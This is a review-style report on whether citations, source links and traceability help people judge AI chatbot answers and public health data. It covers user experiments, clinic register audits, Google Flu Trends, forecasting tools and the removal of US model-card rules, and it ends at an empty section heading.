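In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The researchers found the citations by running a web search on the finished answer. For some participants, they replaced these with links from other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about mortgages. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

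Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones. Each citation appeared only as a number, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%, and gave those answers lower ratings. After checking a random citation, they rated their trust at 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citation.

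People who already doubted an answer may have been the ones who checked it, so checking didn't necessarily cause the lower trust. The result on random citations is also uncertain. A citation number looks the same whether its link is relevant or random, so only people who checked the links could know the difference. Either a few bad links made those people wary of later answers too, or the groups happened to differ from the start. Ding and colleagues also analysed each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences more likely to look like real ones.

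### Accepting right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how people used a chatbot's answers. Each of 308 participants answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw a fictional chatbot's answer to each question, and half of these answers were wrong. Some answers came with three links, some with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with both and some with neither. The paragraph gave reasons for the answer but did not describe how the model had reached it.

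| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Paragraph | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Paragraph and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Readers who could tell right from wrong perfectly would accept every right answer and no wrong ones, a difference of 100 points. With no links or paragraph, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, by 11 points, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. With links, participants accepted right answers more often, by 5 points, but they still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. The effect of links depended on whether the answer was right (p = 0.002), although Kim and colleagues do not list the rise for right answers alone as significant.

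The best display depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If a share *p* of its answers is right, participants decide correctly in

*p* × A + (1 − *p*) × (100 − W)

per cent of cases, where A and W are the percentages of right and wrong answers that they accept. With the figures in the table, links alone do better than links with a paragraph only while *p* is below about 57%. At 90%, links alone give 69% correct decisions and links with a paragraph give 74%, while someone who accepted everything would be right 90% of the time. These figures assume that people would treat a more accurate chatbot in the same way, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

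### Why trust can rise while acceptance falls

The experiments conflict partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. Kim and colleagues' data contain both patterns. When the chatbot was wrong, adding links to a bare answer raised participants' rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Participants also became more confident in the answer they submitted, but they accepted the chatbot's wrong answer less often. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, their result would have looked much like Li and Aral's.

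| Experiment | Chatbot's answers | Links | Participants' task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | Same text with every kind of link | Valid, broken or invented | Rate trust and willingness to share |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers to participants' own questions, not scored | Relevant or random | Rate trust |
| Kim and colleagues | Wrong half of the time | Real and mostly accurate | Submit an answer |

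The quality of the links matters too. Kim and colleagues used real pages that were mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one could often find evidence against a wrong answer. Forty-five participants commented that they had gone against the chatbot because the sources contradicted it. An invented link gives a reader no such evidence, and she can only learn from it that something is wrong if she tries to open it.

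The tasks also gave people different reasons to check the sources. Someone who only has to rate an answer loses nothing by accepting it unchecked. Kim and colleagues' participants had to commit to an answer, although everyone received $3.75 regardless of how many questions they got right.

None of the three experiments included a wrong answer that cited a real source that seemed to support it, such as a health department's outdated rule on how long a sick child must stay home. Opening such a source would make a reader more confident in the wrong answer.

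### How often people open sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened at least one link for 25.8% of the answers that included links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time. The same researchers had earlier asked 16 people to think aloud as they used ChatGPT. The rate in that study was 63.8%, perhaps partly because the participants knew someone was watching.

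People describe themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who regularly use AI chatbots, and 94.7% said they verify answers at least some of the time. Both findings can be true, because the 94.7% includes people who rarely check.

Health questions don't seem to make people open many more links. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), 57 people read a simulated chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health and then answered three true-or-false questions. One of the chatbot's three replies contained an error, and each reply had two links to accurate pages. Thirty-eight people, or two thirds, opened none of the links. One participant wrote, "The reason I use an AI chatbot is to get information in one place."

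Degachi and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct answer, but it was only as much as participants earned in 12 seconds. Checking takes longer than that; in Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants spent 2.1 minutes on questions where they opened a link and 1.1 minutes on those where they did not. Participants who wanted to maximize their hourly earnings would have done better to ignore the links, so these experiments may underestimate how often people check advice that affects their own health.

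When Kim and colleagues' chatbot was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any and 19.5% for those who had no links. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Nearly two thirds of those who opened a link still submitted the wrong answer, perhaps because they skimmed the page or opened one of the three that didn't settle the question.

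These figures also show that reading the sources can't explain the whole benefit of links. Averaged over answers with and without a paragraph, links raised accuracy on wrong answers by about 8 points, and a little under half of that gain came from cases where the participant opened none of them. Some of the gain may be due to chance.

### Placing the evidence beside the claim

If opening a link takes too much time, a designer can show the relevant sentence from the source next to the claim. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about such designs. They liked source excerpts because these took less effort to check, and they tended to prefer text that unfolds within the answer to a pop-up window. All eight were under 30, and people don't always use the features they ask for. Warren and colleagues also cite a fact-checking study in which dropdown buttons with the evidence improved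 people's engagement with sources. That is encouraging, but people already expect to weigh evidence when they are fact-checking.

Warren and colleagues' own experiment, with 5,151 people, can't settle the question because each participant saw a single screenshot with nothing to click, but it does show that a small label helps little. The screenshot contained a right or wrong answer about houseplant care, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The correct medical answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Depending on the group, participants also saw source icons, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, both or neither.

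Across the three topics, participants barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5 respectively. The type of label had little effect on these ratings. Participants rated answers higher when they came with a signal of high confidence (3.77) than with one of low confidence (3.62), and the researchers found no sign that this effect depended on whether the answer was right. Once the researchers revealed which answers were correct, the type of label no longer affected trust.

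Participants rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others. This caution is understandable, but distrusting all medical answers doesn't help readers recognise a wrong dose, and may lead them to reject a correct one.

There is some indirect evidence that people use contrary information when they see it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a few of the chatbot's supporting paragraphs contradicted its wrong answer. In one, the chatbot wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the supporting paragraph contradicted the answer and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory paragraphs, and those questions may have differed in other ways.

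An excerpt can also mislead, because models often quote real text that supports only part of a claim, and readers may assume it supports the rest. A direct test would show two groups the same wrong dose, give one group a link to the prescribing guidance and the other the relevant sentence from it beside the dose, and count how many people in each group rejected the dose.

### Does health literacy protect readers?

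Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information. Degachi and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire about how easy people find tasks such as using a doctor's information to make decisions about an illness. They also gave their chatbot two styles, scientific and friendly. People with low health literacy opened fewer links than people with high health literacy when the chatbot was friendly, but more when it was scientific. One explanation the researchers offer is that people with low health literacy found the technical answers hard to follow and looked for help. Neither style nor health literacy had a detectable effect on how often people accepted the chatbot's answers or how many questions they got right.

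The findings on clicking are too unreliable to guide a design. Only 17 people had low health literacy, and the statistical model estimated 18 parameters from 57 participants. One estimate implies that the scientific style multiplied some readers' visits to the source pages by e⁻⁷¹, or practically zero. An estimate that extreme usually means the model has too little data. Four participants also loaded source pages more than 20 times each, enough to sway the results by themselves.

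The conceptual article *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that source links and digital health literacy protect readers from misinformation only when combined, because even skilled readers can't check evidence that a system hides, and a link is little use to someone who can't understand the source. It says systems should show where an answer came from, which source supports each claim, how strong that source is, how the system produced the answer and what has since been corrected. It also says readers should inspect the evidence, compare independent sources, adjust their confidence and turn to a professional when a mistake could be serious. The article suggests that a visible citation may lead people to stop checking, which would fit the trust that Li and Aral's participants placed in invented links.

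The article contains no new data and presents its six main predictions as hypotheses. It predicts, for example, that links attached to individual claims will do more than a general list of sources to help readers judge how far to trust an answer. It also predicts that literacy teaching and usable links will reinforce each other. A third prediction, about fairness, is that the effort of checking may determine whether links narrow or widen the gap between groups of readers. The article also describes its proposed measures and its safeguards for different levels of risk as unvalidated.

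The related research it cites is mixed. Teaching people to search for the origin of an image made them more willing to do so, but no better at recognising misinformation. A trial in primary care improved parents' digital vaccine literacy and reduced their vaccine hesitancy, but it did not involve AI answers. The argument for combining links with literacy training is reasonable, but health departments don't yet have evidence that the training would stop people from believing a wrong answer with a convincing citation.

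### When a citation improves a decision

A citation corrects a mistake only if the reader looks at the source, the source contradicts the wrong answer, and the reader notices this and believes the source. Suppose that 100 people read a wrong answer and 25 of them open the link. If the source contradicts the answer in 80% of cases and 70% of the readers who could see the contradiction act on it, then

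100 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 14

people avoid the mistake. Even a source that always contradicted the error would raise this only to about 18, whereas getting 60 people to look at the evidence would raise it to about 34. If the link is invented, it shows nobody the right answer, and the people who don't open it may find the mistake more believable.

Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that citations help readers when the sources are real and mostly accurate and readers have to commit to an answer. But it used trivia questions, and the tests of commercial research agents showed that everyday citations are often worse than the ones in the experiment.

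Citations should be most useful to a health department when someone is assigned to check them. An analyst preparing a public statement has more reason to open each source than an online participant whose bonus is worth 12 seconds of pay. She can work faster if the system shows the relevant sentence and its date beside each claim, but she still needs to know whether newer guidance has replaced the source. The department should expect most readers of the published answer not to open the links, so its staff have to check the sources before publication.

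## What has traceability done in public health information systems?

Field studies of traceability usually test several changes at once, so they rarely show what tracing alone achieves. The most direct evidence comes from clinic reporting, where auditors compare reported totals with the original registers. Evaluations of AI tools provide less direct evidence because tracing is at most one of several features. Surveys only record what officials say they need.

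### Comparing reports with clinic registers

In many countries, clinic staff write each patient's details in a paper register. Every month they count the entries and send the total to a district office, which enters it in a national database. If an AI model is trained on this database to forecast malaria, any mistakes the staff made will be in its training data.

An auditor can test a total by counting the register entries again. The result is the verification factor:

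verification factor = cases counted in the register ÷ cases reported

If the register has 84 cases and the clinic reported 105, the factor is 84 ÷ 105 = 0.80. The clinic reported 25% more cases than the auditor can find in the register. A factor above 1 would mean it had reported too few. *Health management information system (HMIS) data verification*, a study in Rwanda, cites World Health Organization guidelines that accept factors from 0.90 to 1.10, so this clinic would fail.

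*Concordance of rapid diagnostic test results* reports that the factor for positive malaria tests in 2023 was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.89) in Nigeria and 0.88 (0.82 to 0.95) in Uganda. Benin and Côte d'Ivoire had no important error overall, although some of their clinics did.

A good overall factor can hide bad reports, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a second clinic has 96 cases in its register but reported only 75. Its factor is 1.28, but the two clinics together have 180 cases in their registers and reported 180, which gives a perfect 1.00.

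*Institutionalized data quality assessments* (Njuguna, Vandi and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in Sierra Leone. In July 2016, auditors counted 11,157 malaria cases in the registers of 79 facilities, while the district databases had 11,702, so the national factor (the register count divided by the reported count) was 0.95. But only 36.8% of the weekly reports were within 5% of the registers. Pujehun district had reported 1,087 cases but had 646 in its registers, while Bo had reported 528 but had 661. Some districts reported a total of 901 cases too many and others 356 too few, and the national factor reflects only the difference of 545. An official deciding how much malaria medicine to send to Bo needs Bo's own factor.

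### Results of repeated audits

*Improving public health information* (Mphatswe, Mate and colleagues, 2012) describes an attempt to correct such errors in KwaZulu-Natal, the South African province with the highest reported HIV prevalence among pregnant women. The data recorded how many women and babies received the tests and drugs that help prevent mothers from passing on the virus. In 2008, health information staff attended training days, and district teams reviewed the data every month. Auditors recounted the registers at 78 randomly chosen clinics and delivery wards before, during and after the programme, and told each facility what they had found.

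The share of values within 10% of the recount rose from 37% to 65%. These percentages exclude values that were missing or wrong by more than 1,000%, which fell from 55% of the total to 37%. If those values count as failures, the share that auditors could confirm rose from about 17% (0.45 × 0.37) to 41% (0.63 × 0.65). This is a larger proportional improvement, but about 59% of the values still failed.

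In *Effects of a health information system data quality intervention on concordance*, Wagenaar, Gimbel and colleagues (2015) followed figures in Mozambique through five levels, from the daily register to the province's electronic database. They counted a missing figure as a mismatch, so gaps in the chain also lowered the share of matches. At 26 facilities, the median share of comparisons that matched within 10% rose from 56.3% to 87.5%. It hardly changed in the year before the data quality programme, increased over the next two years and then levelled off.

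*Effect of data quality improvement intervention on health management information system* (Mulissa, Wendrad and colleagues, 2020) reports monthly verification factors for three Ethiopian districts, from six months before a programme to a year after it. In Duguna Fango, the factor for syphilis tests in pregnancy was 0.47 at first, so the registers showed fewer than half of the reported tests. It rose to 0.93 and stayed there. In Lemu Bilbilu, the factor for first antenatal visits rose from 0.84 to 1.01 but fell to 0.90 after the programme ended. The third district's reports were accurate from the start.

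| Place | Measure | Before | After | What accompanied the audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KwaZulu-Natal | Values within 10% of the recount | 37% | 65% | Training, monthly reviews |
| Sofala, Mozambique | Matches within 10% along the chain | 56.3% | 87.5% | Public ranking of clinics, training, supervision, meetings, equipment |
| Sierra Leone | Weekly malaria reports within 5% | 36.8% | 56.3% | Supervision, electronic reporting |
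| Duguna Fango, Ethiopia | Verification factor for syphilis tests | 0.47 | 0.93 | Training, monthly feedback, a programme to improve maternal care |

### Separating tracing from training and supervision

None of the four studies had a comparison group, and all of them combined audits with other help. The data improved, but the audits, the other help and outside events could each have contributed. In KwaZulu-Natal, for example, donors and the health department were already watching the HIV programme closely. Standard practice also makes the effects of audits hard to separate from those of other help. *Application of a Weighted Absolute Percentage Error-Based Method* compares three widely available audit toolkits, all of which can be part of routine supervision visits and one of which is designed only for that.

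Facility audits can't be the whole explanation for the rise in data completeness in KwaZulu-Natal. Completeness, the share of expected values that had reached the database, rose 38 points, from 26% to 64%, across all 222 facilities in the three districts. Auditors visited 78 of these facilities, or 35%. Even if every value from the audited facilities had been missing at first and present at the end, that would account for only about 35 points of the rise, so some of the unaudited facilities must have improved too.

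A pilot in Malawi included a comparison district. *Direct financial assistance for improved maternal and child health data* reports that in the district with financial support, register completeness rose from 46% to 64%, and agreement between monthly reports and the national database rose from 73% to 94%. Agreement between the reports and recounts of the registers did not change. The comparison district improved very little on any measure. Financial support may therefore improve the completeness of records more easily than the accuracy of counts, though two districts are too few to be sure.

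Mphatswe and colleagues also cite a study of disease reporting in the Peruvian navy. Telephone reminders made reports more punctual, but visits to clinics did not. In some settings, visits made the reports more accurate and reminders did not.

Tracing itself helps most clearly by showing where errors occur. In Sierra Leone, auditors found counting mistakes at 80.6% of the facilities they checked and missing registers at 10.6%. Reports had never reached the district from 5.6% of facilities, and nobody had entered them in the database for 5.4%. Electronic reporting can prevent the last two problems, but not counting mistakes.

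The errors persisted after their sources were known. Auditors found counting mistakes at 73% of facilities in the first round and 86% in the last, but large errors became less common. The share of reports that were more than 20% too high fell from 20.4% to 8.9%, and the share that were more than 20% too low fell from 20.4% to 12.3%.

A trial could isolate the effect of tracing by randomly assigning clinics to receive an audit report, training, both or neither. Auditors would recount the registers in all four groups but show their findings to only the two groups assigned an audit report. Suppose that 40% of clinics' reports were accurate with neither, 50% with training, 55% with an audit report and 65% with both. Showing clinics their discrepancies would then add 15 percentage points, whether or not staff had training.

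Better agreement with the register does not guarantee accurate data. If a nurse never recorded a patient, that patient is missing from both the register and the report. Staff who expect an audit could also change the register to fit the report. Mulissa and colleagues tried to prevent falsification through training, feedback and building trust with health workers.

A recount can also miss a change of definition. During the KwaZulu-Natal study, a data item called "HIV 1st test of baby born to HIV-positive woman" became a count of a particular laboratory test at six weeks or later. The district offices gave the clinics no definition of the new item. Two clinics could therefore have counted different things even if each clinic's total matched its own register.

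Some evidence also links inaccurate data to shortages of medicine for patients. Wagenaar and colleagues compared facilities that had no shortages with facilities that had run out of five essential drugs even though the district store had them. Data agreement was 51.7 percentage points lower in the facilities that had run out. Wrong figures make it hard for managers to restock a clinic. But a badly run clinic may both miscount its patients and forget to order medicine, so correcting the figures alone might not prevent shortages.

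### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu activity from what people typed into Google's search engine. *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, describes how Google compared 50 million common queries with CDC's figures on flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. A linear model then turned searches into an estimate of illness. In simplified form, it was

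log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a + b × log(Q ÷ (1 − Q))

where P is the rate of flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that match the chosen queries, and a and b are numbers that make the formula fit past data.

This formula does not account for why people search. Suppose, for simplicity, that a is 0 and b is 1, so that P equals Q. If 2% of searches match, the estimate is 2%. If alarming news stories raise the share to 4%, the estimate doubles, even if nobody else has fallen ill.

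Choosing 45 queries from 50 million also risks overfitting. If one query in a million had risen and fallen with flu by chance, that would have been 50 queries, enough to fill the whole list.

Early reports put the accuracy of Google's estimates at 97% compared with CDC data. But the estimates were too high between 2011 and 2013, and Google stopped publishing them in 2015 without giving a reason.

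The search data that Google used to choose its queries were not public. *Using internet search queries for infectious disease surveillance* describes how researchers who wanted to apply the idea to other diseases had to think of search terms themselves or take them from Google Correlate, a tool that listed up to 100 terms whose popularity followed a given set of figures. They could build similar models this way but could not repeat Google's selection.

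The failure has two possible explanations. *Social media* attributes the overestimates to news coverage, which made people search for flu, and to illnesses with similar symptoms. On this account, the model drifted because the relationship between searches and flu changed after Google fitted it. Publishing the data would not have prevented that drift. The other explanation is secrecy. Health departments could not see which searches had pushed an estimate up, so they could not judge whether to discount them.

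The two explanations are compatible, since drift can explain why the estimates went wrong and secrecy can help explain why outsiders couldn't repair them. Outsiders could still detect errors by comparing the estimates with a reliable measure of flu. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), who included staff of New York City's health department, did this for 2003 to 2013 in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. To find the cause, outsiders would have needed the weekly counts for each query. They could then have removed the queries that jumped after news reports and rerun the model.

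Researchers also disagree about how badly Google Flu Trends performed. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* calls its reputation for exaggeration "probably misplaced". The most cited critique, by Lazer and colleagues, followed an unusual season in which the errors were much larger than before. That is a fair defence of the system's average performance, but hospitals need flu estimates most in unusual seasons. No open version of the system ran alongside the closed one, so nobody can say how much disclosure would have helped.

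### The Delphi monitoring system

Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, collects public health data and checks them for outbreaks and reporting errors. Its monitoring system covers up to 5 million data points a day, and three people review the results. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group first tried statistical alerts, which came in tens of thousands a day. The reviewers gave up on them and went back to searching charts by hand, guided partly by the news.

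The new software scores each data point by how far it departs from its expected value and lists the most unusual series first. The group therefore doesn't have to set a threshold for millions of series, and reviewers can stop when the remaining items no longer seem worth their time. In a three-month evaluation, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had when searching by hand, although Joshi and colleagues call the old system alert-based. They recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two under the old system.

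Some features do help reviewers trace an unusual number. Reviewers can display a county's figures alongside those of its state and neighbouring counties. For each event, they record its type, severity and whether the data point on the screen was its source. The last feature the developers added shows how a score has changed as agencies revised their data, which can help a reviewer spot anomalies that backfill may soon remove.

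These features can account for only part of the gain. The complete system was about 5 times as fast as an earlier version that showed only the ranked list, so reviewers using the ranking alone were roughly 11 times as fast as when they searched by hand (54 ÷ 5). The later additions included a better interface, filters and overview maps as well as the revision history. The developers introduced them one after another, without a control group, while the reviewers were also gaining practice.

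Speed is also weak evidence of accuracy. Nobody had a complete list of real outbreaks and data errors, so the evaluation can't show how many the reviewers missed. They corrected none of their records during the three months, compared with at least three corrections over a similar period with the ranked list alone. They may have made fewer mistakes or noticed fewer of them. Two reviewers were on the team that built the system, which may have made them more willing to use it.

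Delphi could measure the effect of traceability by hiding the revision history from reviewers on randomly chosen days. If reviewers then reported more apparent outbreaks that disappeared once late data arrived, this would show that the history helps them avoid false alarms.

### Ratings of forecasts with written reasons

Hu, Han and Liu (2026), in *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems*, asked people who work in public health to judge a forecasting system called EpiMap-LLM. The system uses a language model to process recent case numbers along with information on how often a data source reports and how it revises its counts. The model can also write a short explanation of its forecast.

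Twelve practitioners, including epidemiologists and hospital capacity managers, reviewed 30 past cases where holidays or other disruptions had distorted US flu admissions data. For each case, they saw the incomplete data available at the time and forecasts from three systems: EpiMap-LLM, the classical method ARIMA, and a neural network called ContiFormer. They rated each system from 1 to 5 on how well it helped them interpret odd data (clarity), how confident they would be in acting on it (actionability), and how much they trusted it.

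| System | Clarity | Actionability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.15 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| ContiFormer | 2.55 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| EpiMap-LLM, with written reasons | 4.35 | 4.10 | 4.25 |

Only EpiMap-LLM's forecasts came with written explanations, each two sentences long. One explanation attributed a recent fall in admissions to a disruption in reporting and suggested that the true trend was still upward. Hu and colleagues hid the systems' names, but practitioners could easily distinguish EpiMap-LLM from the others by its explanations.

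EpiMap-LLM also made better forecasts. In a separate test on incomplete data, it caught 72% of surges, meaning rises of at least 20% over two weeks. ContiFormer caught 48% and ARIMA 36%. The practitioners may have preferred EpiMap-LLM for its forecasts, its reasons or both. Showing half of them the same forecasts without the reasons would have shown which.

The ratings also don't show whether anyone would have made a better decision. About 31% of EpiMap-LLM's surge warnings in the separate test were false, and the study does not report whether practitioners trusted its wrong forecasts less than its right ones. In other experiments, explanations often made people more likely to accept wrong outputs as well as right ones. Hu and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary.

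A written reason like this is also not a trace, because an official who reads that reporting was disrupted can't tell which hospitals were late or how many admissions were missing. The researchers did not test whether the reasons matched what had changed the forecast. If the system also used the data snapshot to list the hospitals that had not yet reported, the official could call one to check the explanation.

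### What officials say they need

Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed 143 people from 46 countries about forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also held 13 interviews and analysed 11 of them. One question was what had given people confidence in a forecast.

| Reason for confidence | High-income countries | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low-income countries |
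|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the modellers' earlier work | 76% | 75% | 63% | 62% |
| Direct contact with the modellers | 68% | 92% | 54% | 46% |
| Clearly stated uncertainty | 72% | 83% | 34% | 23% |

Transparent assumptions, the answer closest to traceability, mattered to 68% of respondents in high-income countries and 38% in low-income ones, though the groups were small and only 13 people in low-income countries answered this question. Knowing the modellers' work ranked high everywhere. Judging a forecast by who made it is reasonable when there is no time to inspect it, but readers can't tell from even an excellent reputation whether the modeller received complete data.

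Not understanding the modelling methods was a common obstacle in poorer countries, where 17 of 69 respondents reported it, compared with 1 of 47 in high- and upper-middle-income countries. Publishing the code would help these officials less than talking to someone who can explain it. The study's abstract reports an even wider gap for respondents' colleagues, 47% against 3%, but its detailed results don't support those figures. They show 32% in low-income countries, 22% in lower-middle-income countries and 15% in high-income countries.

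Interviewees also described problems with the data behind the forecasts. An official in Madagascar said that "if the data had arrived on time, there wouldn't have been forecasting problems". Others had resisted models from abroad, which they saw as out of touch with local surveillance and imposed without consultation. A record of which local data a model had used might have addressed the complaint about surveillance, but not the one about consultation.

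The respondents came largely from professional networks connected to modelling, and they were recalling events from several years earlier. Politicians were mostly absent.

For *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling*, Crouch, Allen and colleagues (2025) held 16 interviews with 23 people from three state and six local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington. Some interviewees distrusted models because they were unfamiliar, because there were so many of them, or because they doubted the underlying data. Some also remembered forecasts that had been wrong during the pandemic. One state informatics specialist said that policymakers and health officials should not trust COVID-19 forecasts that much, because the forecasts were still not very good. If the specialist is right, better tracing would rightly confirm the distrust.

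Many of their complaints were about the data coming into these systems. Laboratory reports arrive without an address or telephone number. One small county still receives its case reports through a digital fax system. On death certificates, one doctor writes "heart attack" and another "myocardial infarction", and somebody has to recognise that they mean the same thing before a program can count them together.

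Local health departments can also have trouble getting and sharing data. One local specialist described having to request the county's own detailed records from the state, then going back and forth over errors in them. Privacy rules can prevent a department from sharing counts below 11, which in a rural county may cover most diseases in most weeks. The people who know the cases best therefore can't always give modellers the data needed to check a forecast for that county.

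Departments also differ greatly in what they could do with a trace. According to one state employee, some counties' entire public health staff may amount to half of one nurse's time. That nurse will not rerun a model, but could use a line beside each forecast giving the date of the data and the number of hospitals that had reported. A state department with its own informatics staff could use the full record.

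Crouch and colleagues recommend that developers explain the reasoning behind a model, test it with the departments that will use it, and settle data-sharing questions before they start building. These recommendations are sensible given what the interviewees said, but they have not been tested.

### Published reports of AI in routine practice

Harrison (2026), in *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, searched four databases for accounts of how public health professionals in high-income countries actually use AI. Of 5,400 records, only 8 reports qualified. Three were about chatbots, two about symptom checkers, two about tools for summarising evidence and one about forecasting demand for health services.

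Most of the reports did not evaluate effectiveness rigorously, and their findings were mixed. Users found one chatbot helpful. Another was ineffective and, according to the report on it, could undermine trust in the organisation that developed it.

Harrison's review excluded outbreaks, which rules out many of the forecasts and alerts that health departments rely on. The review by Campbell, Goodtree and colleagues covers some of these, but only for COVID-19. Harrison's search ended in July 2025, so it missed the most recent tools.

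Although there are few publications on agencies' use of AI, ASTHO's survey found that most state agencies use it, mainly for office work. Health departments have little reason to write journal articles about office software, and even less reason to write about a chatbot that failed. The eight reports may therefore make these tools look more effective than they are.

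## What do laws and agency rules require systems to disclose?

Health departments publish little about how their AI tools perform, so outsiders depend largely on what the law requires developers and agencies to disclose. Most of these disclosure rules were written for medical care or for decisions about individual people, so they don't apply to most forecasts and outbreak alerts.

### Model cards for predictive tools

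In the United States, the broadest of these rules applied to electronic health records, the software in which hospitals and doctors keep patient data. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, sets the certification standards for this software. Developers can sell uncertified software, but Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, can pay hospitals and doctors less if they don't use certified records. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

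An ONC rule known as HTI-1 required developers of certified software to describe any predictive tool they supplied with it, such as a sepsis alert or a score for the risk that a patient will return to hospital. From January 2025, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains, they had to give users 31 "source attributes", which cover:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
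- its intended use, users and patient population
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

ONC called the result a model card, which went to the hospitals and clinicians who used the software, not to patients or the public. Covington's *HHS proposes changes to the health IT certification program* (2026) notes that the duty applied to tools supplied as part of certified software, so a hospital that bought a separate tool from another company had no right to a card under this rule.

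A card describes a tool as a whole. It could show a hospital that a risk score was trained on patients much younger than the hospital's own, but not why one patient scored 80 or which laboratory result was missing that day. Some problems also arise from how staff use a tool's predictions. The University of California San Francisco, for example, reported bias in a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that staff could double-book those slots. Its predictions led staff to double-book poor and marginalised patients more often. A card might have shown which data the model used, but the harm came from the double-booking.

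### Why ONC removed the cards

In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and to drop the model card requirement from another. The final rule, HTI-5, which ONC published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still drops the model card requirement. According to the National Law Review, developers will no longer have to supply source attributes, let users view and change them, or follow the risk-management requirements for predictive tools. These deletions take effect on 28 December 2026, so the model card requirement will have lasted just under two years.

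ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, presents the changes as a way to cut developers' costs and increase competition. In its earlier proposal, ONC gave four specific reasons for ending the cards, which the California Department of Justice (2026) summarised in a letter opposing the plan:

- Most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use the attributes.
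- No published research shows that the attributes have improved how health organisations evaluate or use AI.
- Other technology companies that make similar tools don't have to supply them.
- Ending the requirement would encourage innovation by reducing developers' work.

ONC came closest to giving a usage figure when it remarked that no public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified an attribute. Some may still have done so, since a hospital committee could have read dozens of cards without publishing anything about it. The National Law Review reports that, for the final rule, ONC relied on developers' statements that most clinical users did not engage with the attributes. Developers are well placed to know how people use their software, but they also save money when the duty ends.

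*HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports projected savings of $1.5 billion in compliance costs. That figure covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

### What hospitals and California objected to

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, based his objections on an inquiry he began in August 2022 into how hospitals use commercial decision tools. Many hospitals told him they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally couldn't see how vendors had built their models, because the vendors treated important details as trade secrets. Some had removed race from their data but didn't report checking whether this had reduced bias.

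He also warned that hospitals would find it harder to obey other laws. Federal anti-discrimination rules, for instance, require them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use variables such as race, sex, age or disability. A hospital can't easily do this if the vendor won't disclose the variables.

To show that providers want the information, he cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The coalition later introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. The survey covered only the coalition's members, who are probably more interested in transparency than the average hospital.

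According to Legal 500, commenters on the proposal warned that deregulation would move work from developers to hospitals and doctors, who would have to check the software themselves and negotiate for features that the rules used to guarantee. They also warned that developers might sell those features as extras. ONC replied that customers were probably paying for the features already and might now see the price of each one. Its analysis assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology instead of lowering their prices.

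### Is a disclosure useful if few people read it?

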